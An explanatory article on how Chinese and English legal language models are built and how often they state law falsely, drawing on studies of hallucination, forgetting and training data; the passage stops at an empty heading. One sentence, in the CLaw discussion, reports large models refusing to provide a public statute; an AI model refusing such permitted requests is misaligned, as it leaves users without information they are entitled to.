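# Specialised legal language models: how they are built and whether they reduce factual error

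## What a legal language model is and what counts as a factual error

A specialised legal language model is a general language model, of the kind behind ChatGPT, that developers have adapted to law. They may train it further on statutes and judgments, train it on legal questions paired with good answers, connect it to a searchable collection of legal texts, or combine these methods. In 2023, university groups in China built a number of these models, including LawGPT, LexiLaw, Lawyer LLaMA and ChatLaw, by adapting openly available models to Chinese law. Their developers intended them for members of the public with a legal problem, as well as students and lawyers.

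Evaluating a legal language model requires comparing it with its base model, the general model its developers started from, and with the best general model available at the time. The first comparison shows what the legal training added, and the second shows whether users gain anything by choosing the specialist. The results can differ because a small model may improve a great deal with legal training and still perform worse than a much larger model without it.

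### How a model learns to write, and why false law comes out fluent

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) explains to lawyers how a language model generates text in response to a user's prompt. The model builds its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far, and selects one. A setting called the temperature controls the selection. At zero the model always selects the most likely token, and at higher values it sometimes selects less likely ones.

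Those probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, a program goes through a very large body of text and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The model learns grammar, style and many facts this way, because facts help to predict text. The second stage, post-training, uses sample answers and feedback to turn the text predictor into an assistant that responds to questions.

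Pretraining rewards resemblance to real text. It contains no separate test for truth, and an invented statute in good legal style resembles real text very closely. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, work out what follows from this. Suppose the training text contained no errors at all. They show that a well-trained model should still produce some false statements, and they do it by linking writing to an easier task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Their imagined test consists half of valid statements and half of errors picked at random. The language model serves as the judge: a statement passes if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The result is this inequality:

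err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of the test that the model gets wrong. |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text, which pretraining tends to make small. Where wrong statements far outnumber right ones, |V|/|E| is close to zero, so the model's rate of false output must be about twice its error rate on the test.

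The researchers use birthdays as an example because no pattern predicts them and each person has 364 wrong dates. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Article numbers and case citations resemble birthdays in that they are hard to infer from other facts. Nothing in the Chinese rule on the age of marriage indicates that it is Article 1047 of a Civil Code with 1,260 articles. The comparison is imperfect because courts and commentators repeat the common articles many times, and a model needs repetition to learn them. On this reasoning, errors should be concentrated in rarely cited provisions and obscure cases.

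Post-training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that grading discourages this. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, award a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank or "I don't know", so a guess always has a better expected score. Legal models seem especially exposed to this pressure because their builders relied on multiple-choice questions from China's national legal qualification examination.

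### Ways of adapting a model to law

Continued pretraining repeats the first stage of training on the raw text of statutes, judgments, and the judicial interpretations in which China's highest court explains how to read a statute. The model is still trained only to predict the next token. This is meant to teach it legal vocabulary and content, but it may also lose earlier abilities, which is called forgetting.

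Instruction tuning trains a model on questions paired with desired answers, which may come from legal experts, published examination keys or another language model. This teaches the model how to structure a legal answer, for instance by naming the relevant article, applying it to the facts and drawing a conclusion. New facts are harder to teach this way. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on unfamiliar information first lowered the rate of false statements and later raised it.

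Changing every weight in a large model takes a lot of computing power, so many legal projects instead used low-rank adaptation, the method introduced in *LoRA* (2021). It freezes the original weights and trains pairs of small matrices in each layer, and the product of each pair is added to a large matrix as a correction. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, which holds 16 million numbers, the pair could be 4,000 by 8 and 8 by 4,000, which together hold 64,000. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the method cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three. Across the models tested in the paper, it matched or exceeded the quality of ordinary fine-tuning.

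Retrieval can work without changing the model's weights. For each question, a program searches a collection of legal texts and adds what it finds to the prompt. The model can then copy an article number from the prompt instead of reconstructing it from its weights, but the answer also depends on the search.

In reward training, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and further training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from human raters, another model or a check against a known answer.

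### Articles in China, precedents in the United States

The form a factual error takes depends on what a legal system treats as authority. China has a civil-law system, in which written codes are the primary source of law. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2023) note in *Lawyer LLaMA* that Chinese judges need legal articles, the numbered provisions of a statute, for every judgment, and that lawyers need them for every piece of advice. A Chinese legal answer therefore tends to name a law and an article number, give the article's content and apply it to the facts.

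The United States has a common-law system, in which earlier court decisions bind later ones. Statutes matter too, but much of the law lies in the cases. An answer must name a case and where it was published, state what the court decided, and account for any later decision that overruled it.

A Chinese reader can thus check much of an answer against a limited set of official texts. An American reader has far more material to check, scattered across more sources, and may have to work out the rule from a long judgment.

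### Five kinds of error

Legal answers go wrong in at least five ways.

- A fabricated article or case does not exist. Huang and colleagues quote a response on the age of marriage that credits the Civil Code with a provision that adults may marry and minors may not. The Code has no such article. In the best-known American instance, a Manhattan lawyer faced sanctions over a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had invented.
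- A miscited article is a real rule under the wrong law title or article number. Another response to the same question gave the correct ages, 22 for men and 20 for women, but cited Article 32 of a set of marriage regulations instead of Article 1047 of the Civil Code.
- Misquoted text changes the words of a real provision or judgment. A single character can be enough. In Chinese contract law a party that takes a 定金 (*dingjin*, a security deposit) and then defaults must pay back double, while a 订金, which sounds the same, is an ordinary advance payment.
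- Repealed law given as current was once correct. China's Civil Code replaced the Tort Liability Law of 2009 at the start of 2021. Cui, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ChatLaw*, print a search result for a question about a photograph misused online, and it lists an article of the 2009 law beside one from the Civil Code. An answer that relied on the older article would be an error of this kind.
- Real law wrongly applied starts from a genuine provision and reaches a conclusion that the provision does not support. Huang and colleagues gave Chinese-LLaMA, an open general model, the article it needed for a question about divorce. Its answer stated that the wife could not start proceedings, whereas the article places that restriction on the husband.

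Dahl and colleagues instead classify errors by what a response conflicts with: the prompt, the training text, or the facts of the world. Meeting one of these standards can mean failing another. If the prompt contains a repealed statute, for example, a response that follows it faithfully misstates the law. Dahl and colleagues measured only conflict with the facts of the world because, they argue, a lawyer cannot tolerate a misstatement of binding law.

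### How often general models erred on US cases

Dahl and colleagues made the first systematic count of such errors. They drew 5,000 published cases each from the US Supreme Court, the federal courts of appeals and the federal district courts. They put more than 800,000 queries to four general models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2). The queries covered 14 tasks, from naming the court that decided a case to stating its central holding, the legal rule for which later courts cite it.

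For nine of the tasks, the response was compared with a known answer. The other five had no ready answer key, so the model was asked the same question twice at a higher temperature, and GPT-4 checked the two responses for contradictions. A contradiction shows that at least one response is wrong, but the method misses errors when the responses are consistent, so it gives only a minimum error rate.

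On the questions with a known answer, the share of false responses ran from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. The rates for GPT-4, the best of the four overall, varied widely by task and court:

| Task given to GPT-4 | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the court that decided the case | 0.0% | 49.1% | 83.1% |
| Give the citation | 68.9% | 46.8% | 27.0% |
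| Name the author of the opinion | 79.9% | 96.2% | 92.1% |
| Quote any passage from the opinion | 85.4% | 63.7% | 74.3% |
| Name a case that the opinion cites | 82.8% | 95.8% | 92.8% |
| Give the year in which the case was overruled | 72.5% | not asked | not asked |
| State the central holding (minimum rate) | 60% | 83% | 77% |

The citation in the question already showed that the case came from the Supreme Court, so the zero in the top row is less impressive than it looks. When asked whether two Supreme Court decisions agreed with each other, a yes-or-no question, GPT-4 was wrong 45% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

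Errors were rarer for prominent cases, and for three of the four models they fell sharply once a Supreme Court case passed the 90th percentile of prominence. This roughly fits the argument about rarely repeated facts. Among Supreme Court cases, errors were most common for the oldest and newest cases and least common for those from 1953 to 1969.

The models also made errors when questions contained false premises. When asked what year a Supreme Court case was overruled, though no court had ever overruled it, GPT-4 gave a year 53% of the time, PaLM 2 every time, and Llama 2 less than 3% of the time. On questions about dissents that nobody had written, Llama 2 had error rates of 0% for the Supreme Court and 2.1% for the courts of appeals, but its output often included the false statement that the case or judge did not exist.

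Some of the error rates depend on how the model was prompted. Except for the central holding, the rates in the table come from prompts that included three worked examples. Without the examples, GPT-4's error rate on quotations from the courts of appeals was 0.1% instead of 63.7%. Dahl and colleagues did not count a refusal to answer as an error, so the most likely explanation is that GPT-4 mostly declined to quote anything without examples.

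The four models and their error rates are long out of date. The study also included no specialised legal model and no retrieval, so it shows the problem that legal specialisation was meant to solve, but not whether specialisation solved it. However, *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026), a theoretical paper, starts from the observation that even the most sophisticated models still routinely produce false information.

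### Why Chinese groups built their own models

The Chinese projects began before those figures appeared, and their builders gave other reasons for them. The Nanjing University group behind LawGPT said that open models, whose weights anyone can download, performed poorly on Chinese legal tasks because they had too little legal knowledge. The group also said that proprietary models, which run on their owners' servers, could not guarantee the privacy of sensitive cases.

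Huang and colleagues also complained that general models lack legal knowledge, since they learn mainly from web pages and Wikipedia. Chinese-LLaMA, for example, wrongly gave 21 as the age at which women may marry. They added that such a model could not use the right article of law even when given its text. Cui and colleagues observed that even GPT-4 produced invented and nonsensical legal output, and they pointed to finance, where BloombergGPT and other specialised models already existed.

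A law firm that keeps its files in-house for privacy needs a model it can run on its own machines, but an open general model meets that need without any legal training. The case for specialisation therefore depends on how much a model knows about law and how well it uses that knowledge.

The four models took these forms in 2023:

| Model | Makers | Date | Base model | What the makers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
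| LawGPT (also spelled LaWGPT) | Nanjing University group | April to May 2023 | Chinese-LLaMA-7B; Chinese-Alpaca-Plus-7B for the last version | Continued pretraining on 500,000 judgments (one version only); instruction tuning on 300,000 to 350,000 legal question-and-answer pairs |
| LexiLaw | Developer with a Tsinghua University address | 2023 | ChatGLM-6B | Tuning on general dialogue, legal questions, statutes, reference books and judgments; optional retrieval |
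| Lawyer LLaMA | Peking University | May 2023 | Chinese-LLaMA-13B | Continued pretraining on legal text; instruction tuning on examination questions and consultations; retrieval of articles |
| ChatLaw, first version | Peking University | June 2023 | Ziya-LLaMA-13B | Instruction tuning with LoRA on legal questions, statutes and examination questions; retrieval |

The labels 6B, 7B and 13B give the number of weights in billions, and all four models are small. The LaWGPT project page (2023) warns that limited data and a small model may produce wrong results on factual questions, and it forbids use in real legal settings. The LexiLaw entry follows SourcePulse's *LexiLaw*, a catalogue summary of the project's code page, which also lists reward training as future work. Lawyer LLaMA's size comes from *Enhancing Legal Expertise in Large Language Models through Composite Model Integration* (Liu,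 Zhu and Lu, 2024), which also records a larger ChatLaw with 33 billion weights, built on the Anima model.

Three separate projects have used the name LawGPT. One is the Nanjing model. Another is LawGPT 1.0, an English-only assistant that Nguyen (2023), in *A Brief Report on LawGPT 1.0*, built on GPT-3 at the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo. A non-disclosure agreement covers its details, and Nguyen reports competitive accuracy without giving any figures. Four students at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built the third, LawGPT_zh, also called LAW-GPT and XieZhi. According to SourcePulse's *LAW-GPT*, they tuned ChatGLM-6B with LoRA on 92,000 questions with statutory references and 52,000 further question-and-answer pairs, which can be done on four consumer graphics cards.

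The mix-up also appears in research papers. Liu and colleagues describe the Nanjing model, with its 500,000 Chinese judgments, but credit it to Nguyen's report on the English one. Cui and colleagues cite "LawGPT" as proof that fine-tuning alone leaves many false answers, but give no reference, so their criticism could apply to either of the Chinese projects. The projects also share data, with LexiLaw trained partly on the datasets of both LawGPT_zh and Lawyer LLaMA.

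## Training a general model further on legal texts

Of the four Chinese models from 2023, LawGPT and Lawyer LLaMA went through continued pretraining before instruction tuning. The amount of text used for continued pretraining has grown quickly since then. The Nanjing group trained LawGPT on 500,000 documents, while a Tsinghua University group used about 100 billion tokens for LegalOne, a family of Chinese legal models from 2026.

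### Choosing a base model

A developer can start from a base model, which only predicts text, or from one already post-trained as an assistant. The LaWGPT group started from an assistant, Chinese-Alpaca-Plus-7B. Huang and colleagues started Lawyer LLaMA from Chinese-LLaMA, a version of Meta's LLaMA with added training on Chinese. In *LegalOne*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the base versions of Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights.

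A developer who plans to train a model at length on raw legal text has good reason to start from a base model, which has not been post-trained to answer questions. Statutes and judgments contain few exchanges between a user and an assistant, so long training on them can weaken a post-trained model's ability to answer questions, and the developer then has to restore it.

### Collecting and cleaning the corpus

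The LaWGPT documents cover civil, criminal and administrative law. The group's printed sample is an appeal ruling from Liaoning province in a dispute between a school and a renovation company. The appeal court finds that the lower court overlooked a claim about an air-conditioning contract, cites Article 177 of the Civil Procedure Law without quoting it, and sends the case back for a new trial. A model can learn from such rulings which article numbers go with which situations, but it can learn the wording of the articles only if the corpus also contains the statutes. Huang and colleagues included statutes in their corpus, along with judicial interpretations, judgments, court news and articles explaining the law to the public, all taken from the websites of China's courts.

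In *SaulLM-7B*, Colombo, Pires and colleagues (2024) describe the cleaning of English legal text in more detail. They gathered 94 billion tokens of court opinions, legislation, company filings, patents and other legal text to further train Mistral 7B, an open general model. Much of it came from PDF files, so they removed page and line numbers that had ended up in the middle of sentences. They then discarded paragraphs with high perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so garbled characters and foreign-language passages raise it. After they had also removed duplicates, 30 billion tokens remained.

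Li and colleagues added an age filter that kept only legal documents from the past five years, and they gave priority to statutory provisions still in force. For a model published in 2026, the cutoff falls at about the time the Civil Code replaced the older civil statutes, so the filter removes much of the text based on repealed law. Some will remain, because courts can still apply an old statute to events from before 2021. They also dropped web pages that an automatic scorer rated as having little educational value, documents under about 200 characters, and any text with a perplexity above 30.

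Part of the LegalOne corpus is synthetic. A much larger Qwen3 model wrote out the reasoning that legal papers, commentaries and textbooks leave implicit, and it paraphrased source texts in other styles. Paraphrasing is meant to help a model learn more from each token, but it suits statutes less well because a paraphrased article loses the wording that a lawyer must quote. Li and colleagues used a program that scores the similarity of two texts to remove paraphrases whose meaning had changed. Such a program may well miss cases where a near-synonym replaces a legal term.

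### Mixing in general text

The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, in which the developer continues to train the model on the kind of text it originally learned from. Huang and colleagues mixed in samples from two general Chinese collections and from C4, an English web collection.

Replay is difficult in practice because most companies do not publish their training data. Mistral had not, so Colombo and colleagues substituted text from Wikipedia, the question-and-answer site StackExchange and the code site GitHub, which made up about 2% of the mix. SaulLM-7B beat Mistral's assistant on four of five kinds of legal task but lost on the fifth, in which the model must apply a rule to facts and state the conclusion. The group attributed this to weak deductive reasoning and suggested adding mathematics to the training data. For two much larger successors, described in *SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B*,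 Colombo, Pires and colleagues (2024) again used 2% general text and added 5% mathematics, which they found useful for retaining reasoning.

In the Korean project *LEGALMIDM*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained an 11.5-billion-parameter model from the telecoms company KT on either legal text alone or legal text plus Korean web text, then instruction-tuned both versions on the same mixture. The version trained with web text did better on most of the legal tasks, so general text seems to improve legal performance as well as protect the model's other abilities.

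Part of the gain from the mixed corpus may come from its size, since adding 1.57 billion tokens of web text to about 0.77 billion tokens of legal text tripled the amount of training data. Jang and colleagues also tested only one base model, which they acknowledge as a limitation. After all its training, their model scored 65% on legal multiple-choice questions, against 45% for the best of four larger general models. On open legal questions graded by GPT-4o, however, it scored 6.10 points, below the 6.49 scored by EXAONE-3.5-32B, a general model.

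The projects differ enormously in how much general text they used:

| Model | Legal text | General text in the mix |
|---|---|---|
| LawGPT | 500,000 documents | None described |
| Lawyer LLaMA | Text from court websites, amount not stated | Chinese and English samples, share not stated |
| SaulLM-7B | 30 billion tokens | About 2% |
| SaulLM-54B and SaulLM-141B | More than 500 billion tokens | About 2%, plus 5% mathematics |
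| LegalMidm | 0.77 billion tokens | About 67% |
| LegalOne | About 60 billion tokens | 40% |

### Training on the next token

For the training itself, the LaWGPT group writes the quantity to minimise, called the loss, as

L = E[ −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₀, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

Here x₀, x₁ and so on are the tokens of one document, and p is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token, given everything before it. E stands for the average over all documents. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.9, that token adds 0.11 to the loss. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token.

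The Nanjing group did this further training on eight graphics cards, while Colombo and colleagues used 256 for SaulLM-7B. The Nanjing group ran one epoch, or one pass through the documents, using LoRA with a rank of 16, meaning that the small trained matrices are 16 numbers wide. A pair of them holds about 0.8% as many numbers as the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix it adjusts. The benefit of training on LawGPT's 500,000 documents remains unknown because the group compared the finished model with the original LLaMA 7B, not with Chinese-Alpaca-Plus, the model it had started from.

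### Legal language and exact provisions

Huang and colleagues did measure the step on its own. They tested Lawyer LLaMA immediately before and after continued pretraining, on two legal tasks and four general ones:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the criminal charge from the facts | 18.89% | 73.56% |
| True-or-false examination items on marriage law | 49.73% | 53.52% |
| C3 (questions about Chinese dialogues) | 49.40% | 56.34% |
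| CMNLI (does one Chinese sentence follow from another?) | 31.09% | 32.93% |
| SciQ (science questions in English) | 89.60% | 83.30% |
| PIQA (everyday physical common sense in English) | 76.50% | 77.91% |

The first two rows show very different gains. For the charge task, the researchers picked nine charges that are hard to tell apart and took 100 real cases for each, so random guessing would score 11%. They attached each possible charge to the facts and counted the version with the lowest perplexity as the model's answer, so the model did not have to write anything. Criminal judgments state the facts before the charge, so a model trained on many of them should assign the lowest perplexity to the correct charge. Some of the test cases may also have been in the training data, which would inflate the score.

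The 1,116 marriage-law items come from the national judicial examination. Before the legal training, the model did no better than chance on them, and afterwards it got about 42 more right. A false statement in such an item can match a true one in style and differ only in an exception or a condition, so familiarity with legal style does not help much.

A preliminary experiment by the same group supports this. Even after repeated training on the articles during this stage, the model could not use them correctly in its answers. It cited irrelevant articles or replaced a legal term with a similar word that had a very different legal meaning. The group therefore added a search for articles so that the model could read them when answering.

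The training loss explains much of this, because it weights every token equally. In a ruling like LawGPT's sample, most tokens belong to phrases that recur across rulings and only a handful identify the article, so a model can lower its loss a long way by learning the phrases. The model also gives near-synonyms a high probability, because either word would fit in most sentences and it has no signal that a statute allows only one. A model needs repetition to learn article numbers, as it does for the birthdays in the argument of Kalai and colleagues.

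English results suggest a similar split, with a modest gain in predicting legal prose and a clearer gain on legal tasks. On legal documents written after the models' training data had been collected, SaulLM-7B had a median perplexity of 8.69, against 9.20 for Mistral 7B. For legal tasks, Colombo and colleagues used LegalBench-Instruct, their simplified version of a collection of American legal reasoning tasks, most of which need only a short answer. SaulLM-7B scored 0.59 with general instruction tuning alone and 0.61 with legal instructions added, against 0.55 for Mistral's own assistant.

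The two assistants had different instruction data, however, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of legal pretraining. In the later study, Colombo and colleagues isolated it by giving the 54-billion-weight Mixtral model the same instruction and preference training with and without legal pretraining first. The legal pretraining raised the benchmark score by about 7%. Both of the larger SaulLM models also beat the May 2024 version of GPT-4 on this benchmark, though they were slightly worse than the general assistants at following ordinary instructions. The researchers note that the base models had probably already seen most of these public legal texts, which suggests that some of the gain came from repetition.

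Direct tests of knowledge show much smaller gains. In *Adapting Large Language Models to Domains via Reading Comprehension*, Cheng, Huang and Wei (2023) trained LLaMA-7B further on American court opinions, and its score on a test of legal facts rose from 45.0 to 45.6. When they tuned the models on legal tasks before testing, the gain was larger, from 42.0 to 45.4.

Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Decoder at Scale*, more recently tested Qwen3 models on LawBench, a 2023 benchmark of 20 Chinese legal tasks. For continued pretraining, they used legal questions and answers turned into plain text. This nearly doubled the score for reciting an article of law, from 24.34 to 48.07. But the score on legal knowledge questions fell from 37.20 to 31.40, and the model got worse at naming the article that fits a set of facts. Searching for relevant documents and adding them to the prompt raised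 the knowledge score to 92.00. If the search used the same corpus, which would be the natural comparison, the training text contained most of the answers, but the trained model often failed to produce them.

Large general models still make errors about legal texts. *CLaw* (2025) tested them on Chinese statutes, whose articles are divided into paragraphs and sub-paragraphs. For many statutes, even the best models were right less than half the time at these lower levels. They gave text from outdated versions, attached the wrong number to a real provision, or refused to provide a public statute. The models' ranking did not follow their size, so the researchers suggest that heavier repetition in the training data may matter more.

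### How LegalOne introduces unfamiliar text

The training program controls how far the weights move after each batch through a number called the learning rate. Developers usually end pretraining at a very low learning rate, and at that rate a model takes in new material slowly. Li and colleagues therefore raised the rate again, to a peak of 0.0003, but larger steps can also overwrite old knowledge. They analyse the danger with a standard approximation, here with simplified symbols:

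expected change in loss ≤ −η(1 − ηh/2)·G + (η²h/2)·V

The learning rate is η. G is the squared size of the average correction computed from the training text, and V measures how much the corrections vary from batch to batch. The curvature h describes how sharply the loss bends as the weights move. A negative result means that the model improves. Doubling η less than doubles the useful first term but quadruples the harmful second one. Li and colleagues argue that unfamiliar text raises both h and V, so a rising learning rate combines badly with a large amount of unfamiliar text.

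One study tested how the order of training text affects forgetting, using a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 10 billion tokens of legal text sorted by perplexity into familiar, middling and unfamiliar groups. The researchers compared four orderings: a constant mixture, familiar to unfamiliar, unfamiliar to familiar, and familiar text only followed by a constant mixture. Every 100 steps they measured the loss on Chinese Wikipedia, as a stand-in for the model's original training data. The loss on the legal text fell steadily even where the loss on Wikipedia jumped, so a developer who watches only the training loss will miss forgetting. Stretches of purely unfamiliar text did lasting damage, and training was least stable while the learning rate was rising.

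Their solution, called Plasticity-Adjusted Sampling, ties the choice of text to the learning rate. It sorts the corpus into groups by perplexity and draws from group i with probability

Pᵢ = wᵢ·exp(λ·Iᵢ·(1 − α)) / Σⱼ wⱼ·exp(λ·Iⱼ·(1 − α))

In this formula, wᵢ is the group's target long-run share, and α is the current learning rate divided by its peak. I is 1 for the most familiar group and 0 for all others, so only that group gets a boost, and the constant λ sets the boost's strength. Li and colleagues set λ to 5 and the long-run share of familiar text to 20%.

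At the start of training α is 0, so the familiar group's weight is 0.2 × e⁵, or about 29.7. The other groups keep their combined weight of 0.8, so familiar text makes up 29.7 / 30.5 of the data, about 97%. At half the peak learning rate the boost is e²·⁵, or about 12.2, and the share is 2.44 / 3.24, about 75%. The share falls to 40% at 80% of the peak learning rate and to 20% at the peak. Most of the change comes late in the warm-up, which lasts 2,000 steps of about 4 million tokens each, or about 8 billion tokens in all.

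Familiar text means text that the model already predicts well, which includes some legal writing but not all general writing. General text makes up 40% of the corpus, while familiar text has a long-run share of 20%.

### How much models forget, and other remedies

This stage raised LegalOne's legal scores at all three sizes. Its effect on general ability was mixed. The table compares instruction tuning alone with the same tuning after continued pretraining, in per cent:

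| Test | 1.7 billion weights | 4 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 62.6 → 49.0 | 74.7 → 77.7 | 84.0 → 83.7 |
| Math500 (harder mathematics) | 24.6 → 26.8 | 33.4 → 61.0 | 60.6 → 65.6 |
| C-Eval (Chinese examinations in many subjects) | 45.0 → 38.8 | 41.7 → 59.4 | 69.3 → 65.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that their sampling method limits forgetting, and that the smallest model is too small to hold both old and new knowledge. The table's middle column supports these conclusions, but the largest model also lost four points on C-Eval. The table leaves out the base models as they were before this training, so it does not show how much ability each model lost overall. The group's stage-by-stage comparison also lacks a full-size model trained with ordinary sampling. Support for the sampling method therefore comes mainly from the 0.6-billion-weight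 experiment and the theory.

Independent evidence supports the advice to use a larger model. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) examined Qwen2.5 models that their developer had specialised in code and in mathematics. Forgetting was low to moderate, and lower in larger models. Improvement in the specialty rarely carried over to other subjects.

The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes replay as simple, widely used and often effective. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites work by Kotha and Liang in which replaying general text also improved the target task, and made the new data up to 2.06 times as efficient. That fits the Korean result. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* also reports that models trained on the specialist data during their original pretraining kept an advantage under every replay setting. University groups adapting someone else's model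 cannot add the data at that stage.

Some developers introduce legal text gradually and use a low learning rate. *Mecellem Models* (2026) describes training a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights for Turkish law in four phases, moving from general texts to legal ones and then to complex regulations. The second phase repeated some academic legal text from the first. The highest learning rate was 0.00005, a sixth of LegalOne's.

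Cheng and colleagues found that further training on raw text made their models worse at answering questions directly in medicine and finance, but not in law, where the average score rose slightly from 34.2 to 35.0. They therefore turned each document into a reading exercise, using a program that searched the text for patterns and added questions after it. For example, when "Therefore" joined two sentences, the program added a question about whether the first implies the second. It also used a document's title as the answer to a request for a summary. For law, they mixed these exercises with general instructions in equal parts. The resulting models outperformed the original LLaMA in all three fields.

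Another approach repairs the model after training by merging it with the model it came from. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) tested this on German clinical models, using a method that blends two sets of weights along a curve between them. In all eight combinations of model family and size, the merged model matched or exceeded the original model's average on general tests. It is unclear whether merging would preserve article numbers as well as it preserves general ability, since blending could blur the details that took the most repetition to learn.

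Wei and colleagues avoid changing the base model at all. They train a separate, smaller model on the legal corpus, partly to imitate the results of a search through that corpus, and then combine the two sets of next-token probabilities:

p_final = (1 − α)·p_base + α·p_memory

Here α is the weight given to the smaller model. The base model cannot forget anything because its parameters stay fixed, and a developer can remove the legal part or replace it with a medical one. Adding a legal memory of 1.7 billion parameters raised the average LawBench score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 8.97 points.

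Forgetting can also occur later, during post-training. *CapTrack* (2026) compared post-training on legal data with post-training on Tulu 3, a large general collection, using the same model and method. General data caused slightly more forgetting in mathematics and reasoning than legal data did, but less in handling reworded prompts. Mixing general data into the legal set did not reliably reduce forgetting, so replay may be less dependable in post-training than in continued pretraining.

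## Teaching the model to answer legal questions

After continued pretraining, a model can extend a judgment from its opening paragraph, but it has not been trained to answer questions. It may respond to a question about divorce with another question about divorce, because web pages often list different people's questions one after another. Instruction tuning trains it to answer, using questions paired with desired answers.

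The developer's main choice is where to get the training answers. Lawyers write reliable answers, but they are slow and expensive. Examination keys are also reliable, but they often give only a letter for each question. Another language model can write hundreds of thousands of full answers cheaply, and the Chinese projects have relied heavily on this method.

### What the training program rewards

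Instruction tuning minimises almost the same loss as continued pretraining. For one pair it is

L = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | q, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Here q is the question, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the sample answer. The sum usually covers only the answer, so the model gets no training in writing questions.

As in continued pretraining, every token counts equally in the loss, whether or not the answer states the law correctly. Suppose a sample answer about the age of marriage cites Article 1046 of the Civil Code, which concerns the couple's consent, instead of Article 1047. Many models split numbers into single digits, so this answer differs from a correct one by one token in perhaps two hundred. Training raises the probability of the wrong digit along with the rest, and the error does not show up in the average loss.

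### ChatGPT as a writer of legal answers

The Nanjing group tuned LawGPT on three subsets of 200,000, 20,000 and 80,000 samples, and used ChatGPT to polish the last of them. The data include legal dialogues and material from the national judicial examination. The group's report gives the total as 300K in one place and 30K in another. The larger figure must be right, since the subsets add up to it and the LaWGPT project page also gives 300,000 pairs. The 30K could easily be a mistranslation of "30w", the form used on the project page, where w stands for the Chinese unit 万 (ten thousand).

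Polishing an existing answer leaves ChatGPT less to do than writing a new one, because the original already gives the conclusion. ChatGPT can still introduce mistakes when it adds reasons to a brief answer or cites an article of law that the original did not name.

The students who built LAW-GPT put legal sources into ChatGPT's prompt to generate training data. SourcePulse describes the method as Self-Instruct, in which a model generates new questions and answers, guided here by statutes and real cases. With the provision in the prompt, ChatGPT can copy the rule instead of reconstructing it, but it can still misapply the rule to the situation it makes up.

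### Lawyer LLaMA's comparison of three kinds of answer

The Lawyer LLaMA group tested how much the source of the training answers matters. It used ChatGPT to write 42,000 explanations of legal examination questions. For another 6,000, it gave ChatGPT the correct answer and asked it only to explain that answer. Legal experts wrote a further 850. The group tuned versions of the model on these sets, and three annotators ranked the versions' answers to 37 questions on marriage law.

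The version tuned on the 850 expert explanations did best, although its training set was about a fiftieth the size of the largest ChatGPT set. The group also compared the two kinds of ChatGPT explanation, using 6,000 of each. The annotators preferred the version tuned on explanations that ChatGPT wrote after being given the answer 40.54% of the time, and the other version 28.38%. The remaining 31% were presumably ties.

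It makes sense that supplying the answer helps, because without it ChatGPT may pick a wrong option and argue for it, which makes the training sample a well-written argument for a false conclusion. When the prompt includes the answer, the conclusion is right, but the reasons may still be wrong, because a model told to justify option B will produce some justification for it. Supplying the answer should therefore remove wrong conclusions more reliably than it removes invented or miscited articles.

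The experiment used only 37 questions, all from one branch of law, and the gap between 40.54% and 28.38% amounts to four or five questions. The annotators ranked the answers and did not count errors, so a clear, well-organised answer could beat a more accurate one. The result is decent evidence that a few good samples can outdo many mediocre ones, but weaker evidence about factual error.

It also raises the question of why so few projects have paid experts to write more. Li, Ai and colleagues (2024) paid 18 people who had passed the legal qualification examination 0.70 dollars for each approved question in *LexEval*, a benchmark of Chinese legal tasks. The 6,250 questions cost 4,375 dollars in total. A full explanation takes longer to write than a test question, so it would cost more, but the price would probably still be low compared with the cost of computing.

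Some later projects have used experts to design the data more than to write it. *PoliLegalLM* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese model for legal and government work. Legal experts annotated a subset of the samples and set a standard format for each kind of task. Programs then turned service logs, police incident reports and case documents into questions with answers. Answers taken from these official records do not depend on another model's knowledge of law. A small scoring model helped to discard weak examples.

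The PoliLegalLM tuning set holds 1,834,198 samples, of which 618,052 are political and legal and the rest general. The political and legal samples include 67,913 that teach the provisions of national and Zhejiang provincial law and 82,257 that teach document drafting. The PoliLegalLM paper reports that tuning on many different tasks at once could be unstable. Training therefore began with one basic task, predicting the charge, the applicable law and the penalty from the facts of a case. The other tasks followed, with several mixed together to limit forgetting.

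### LexiLaw and its three versions

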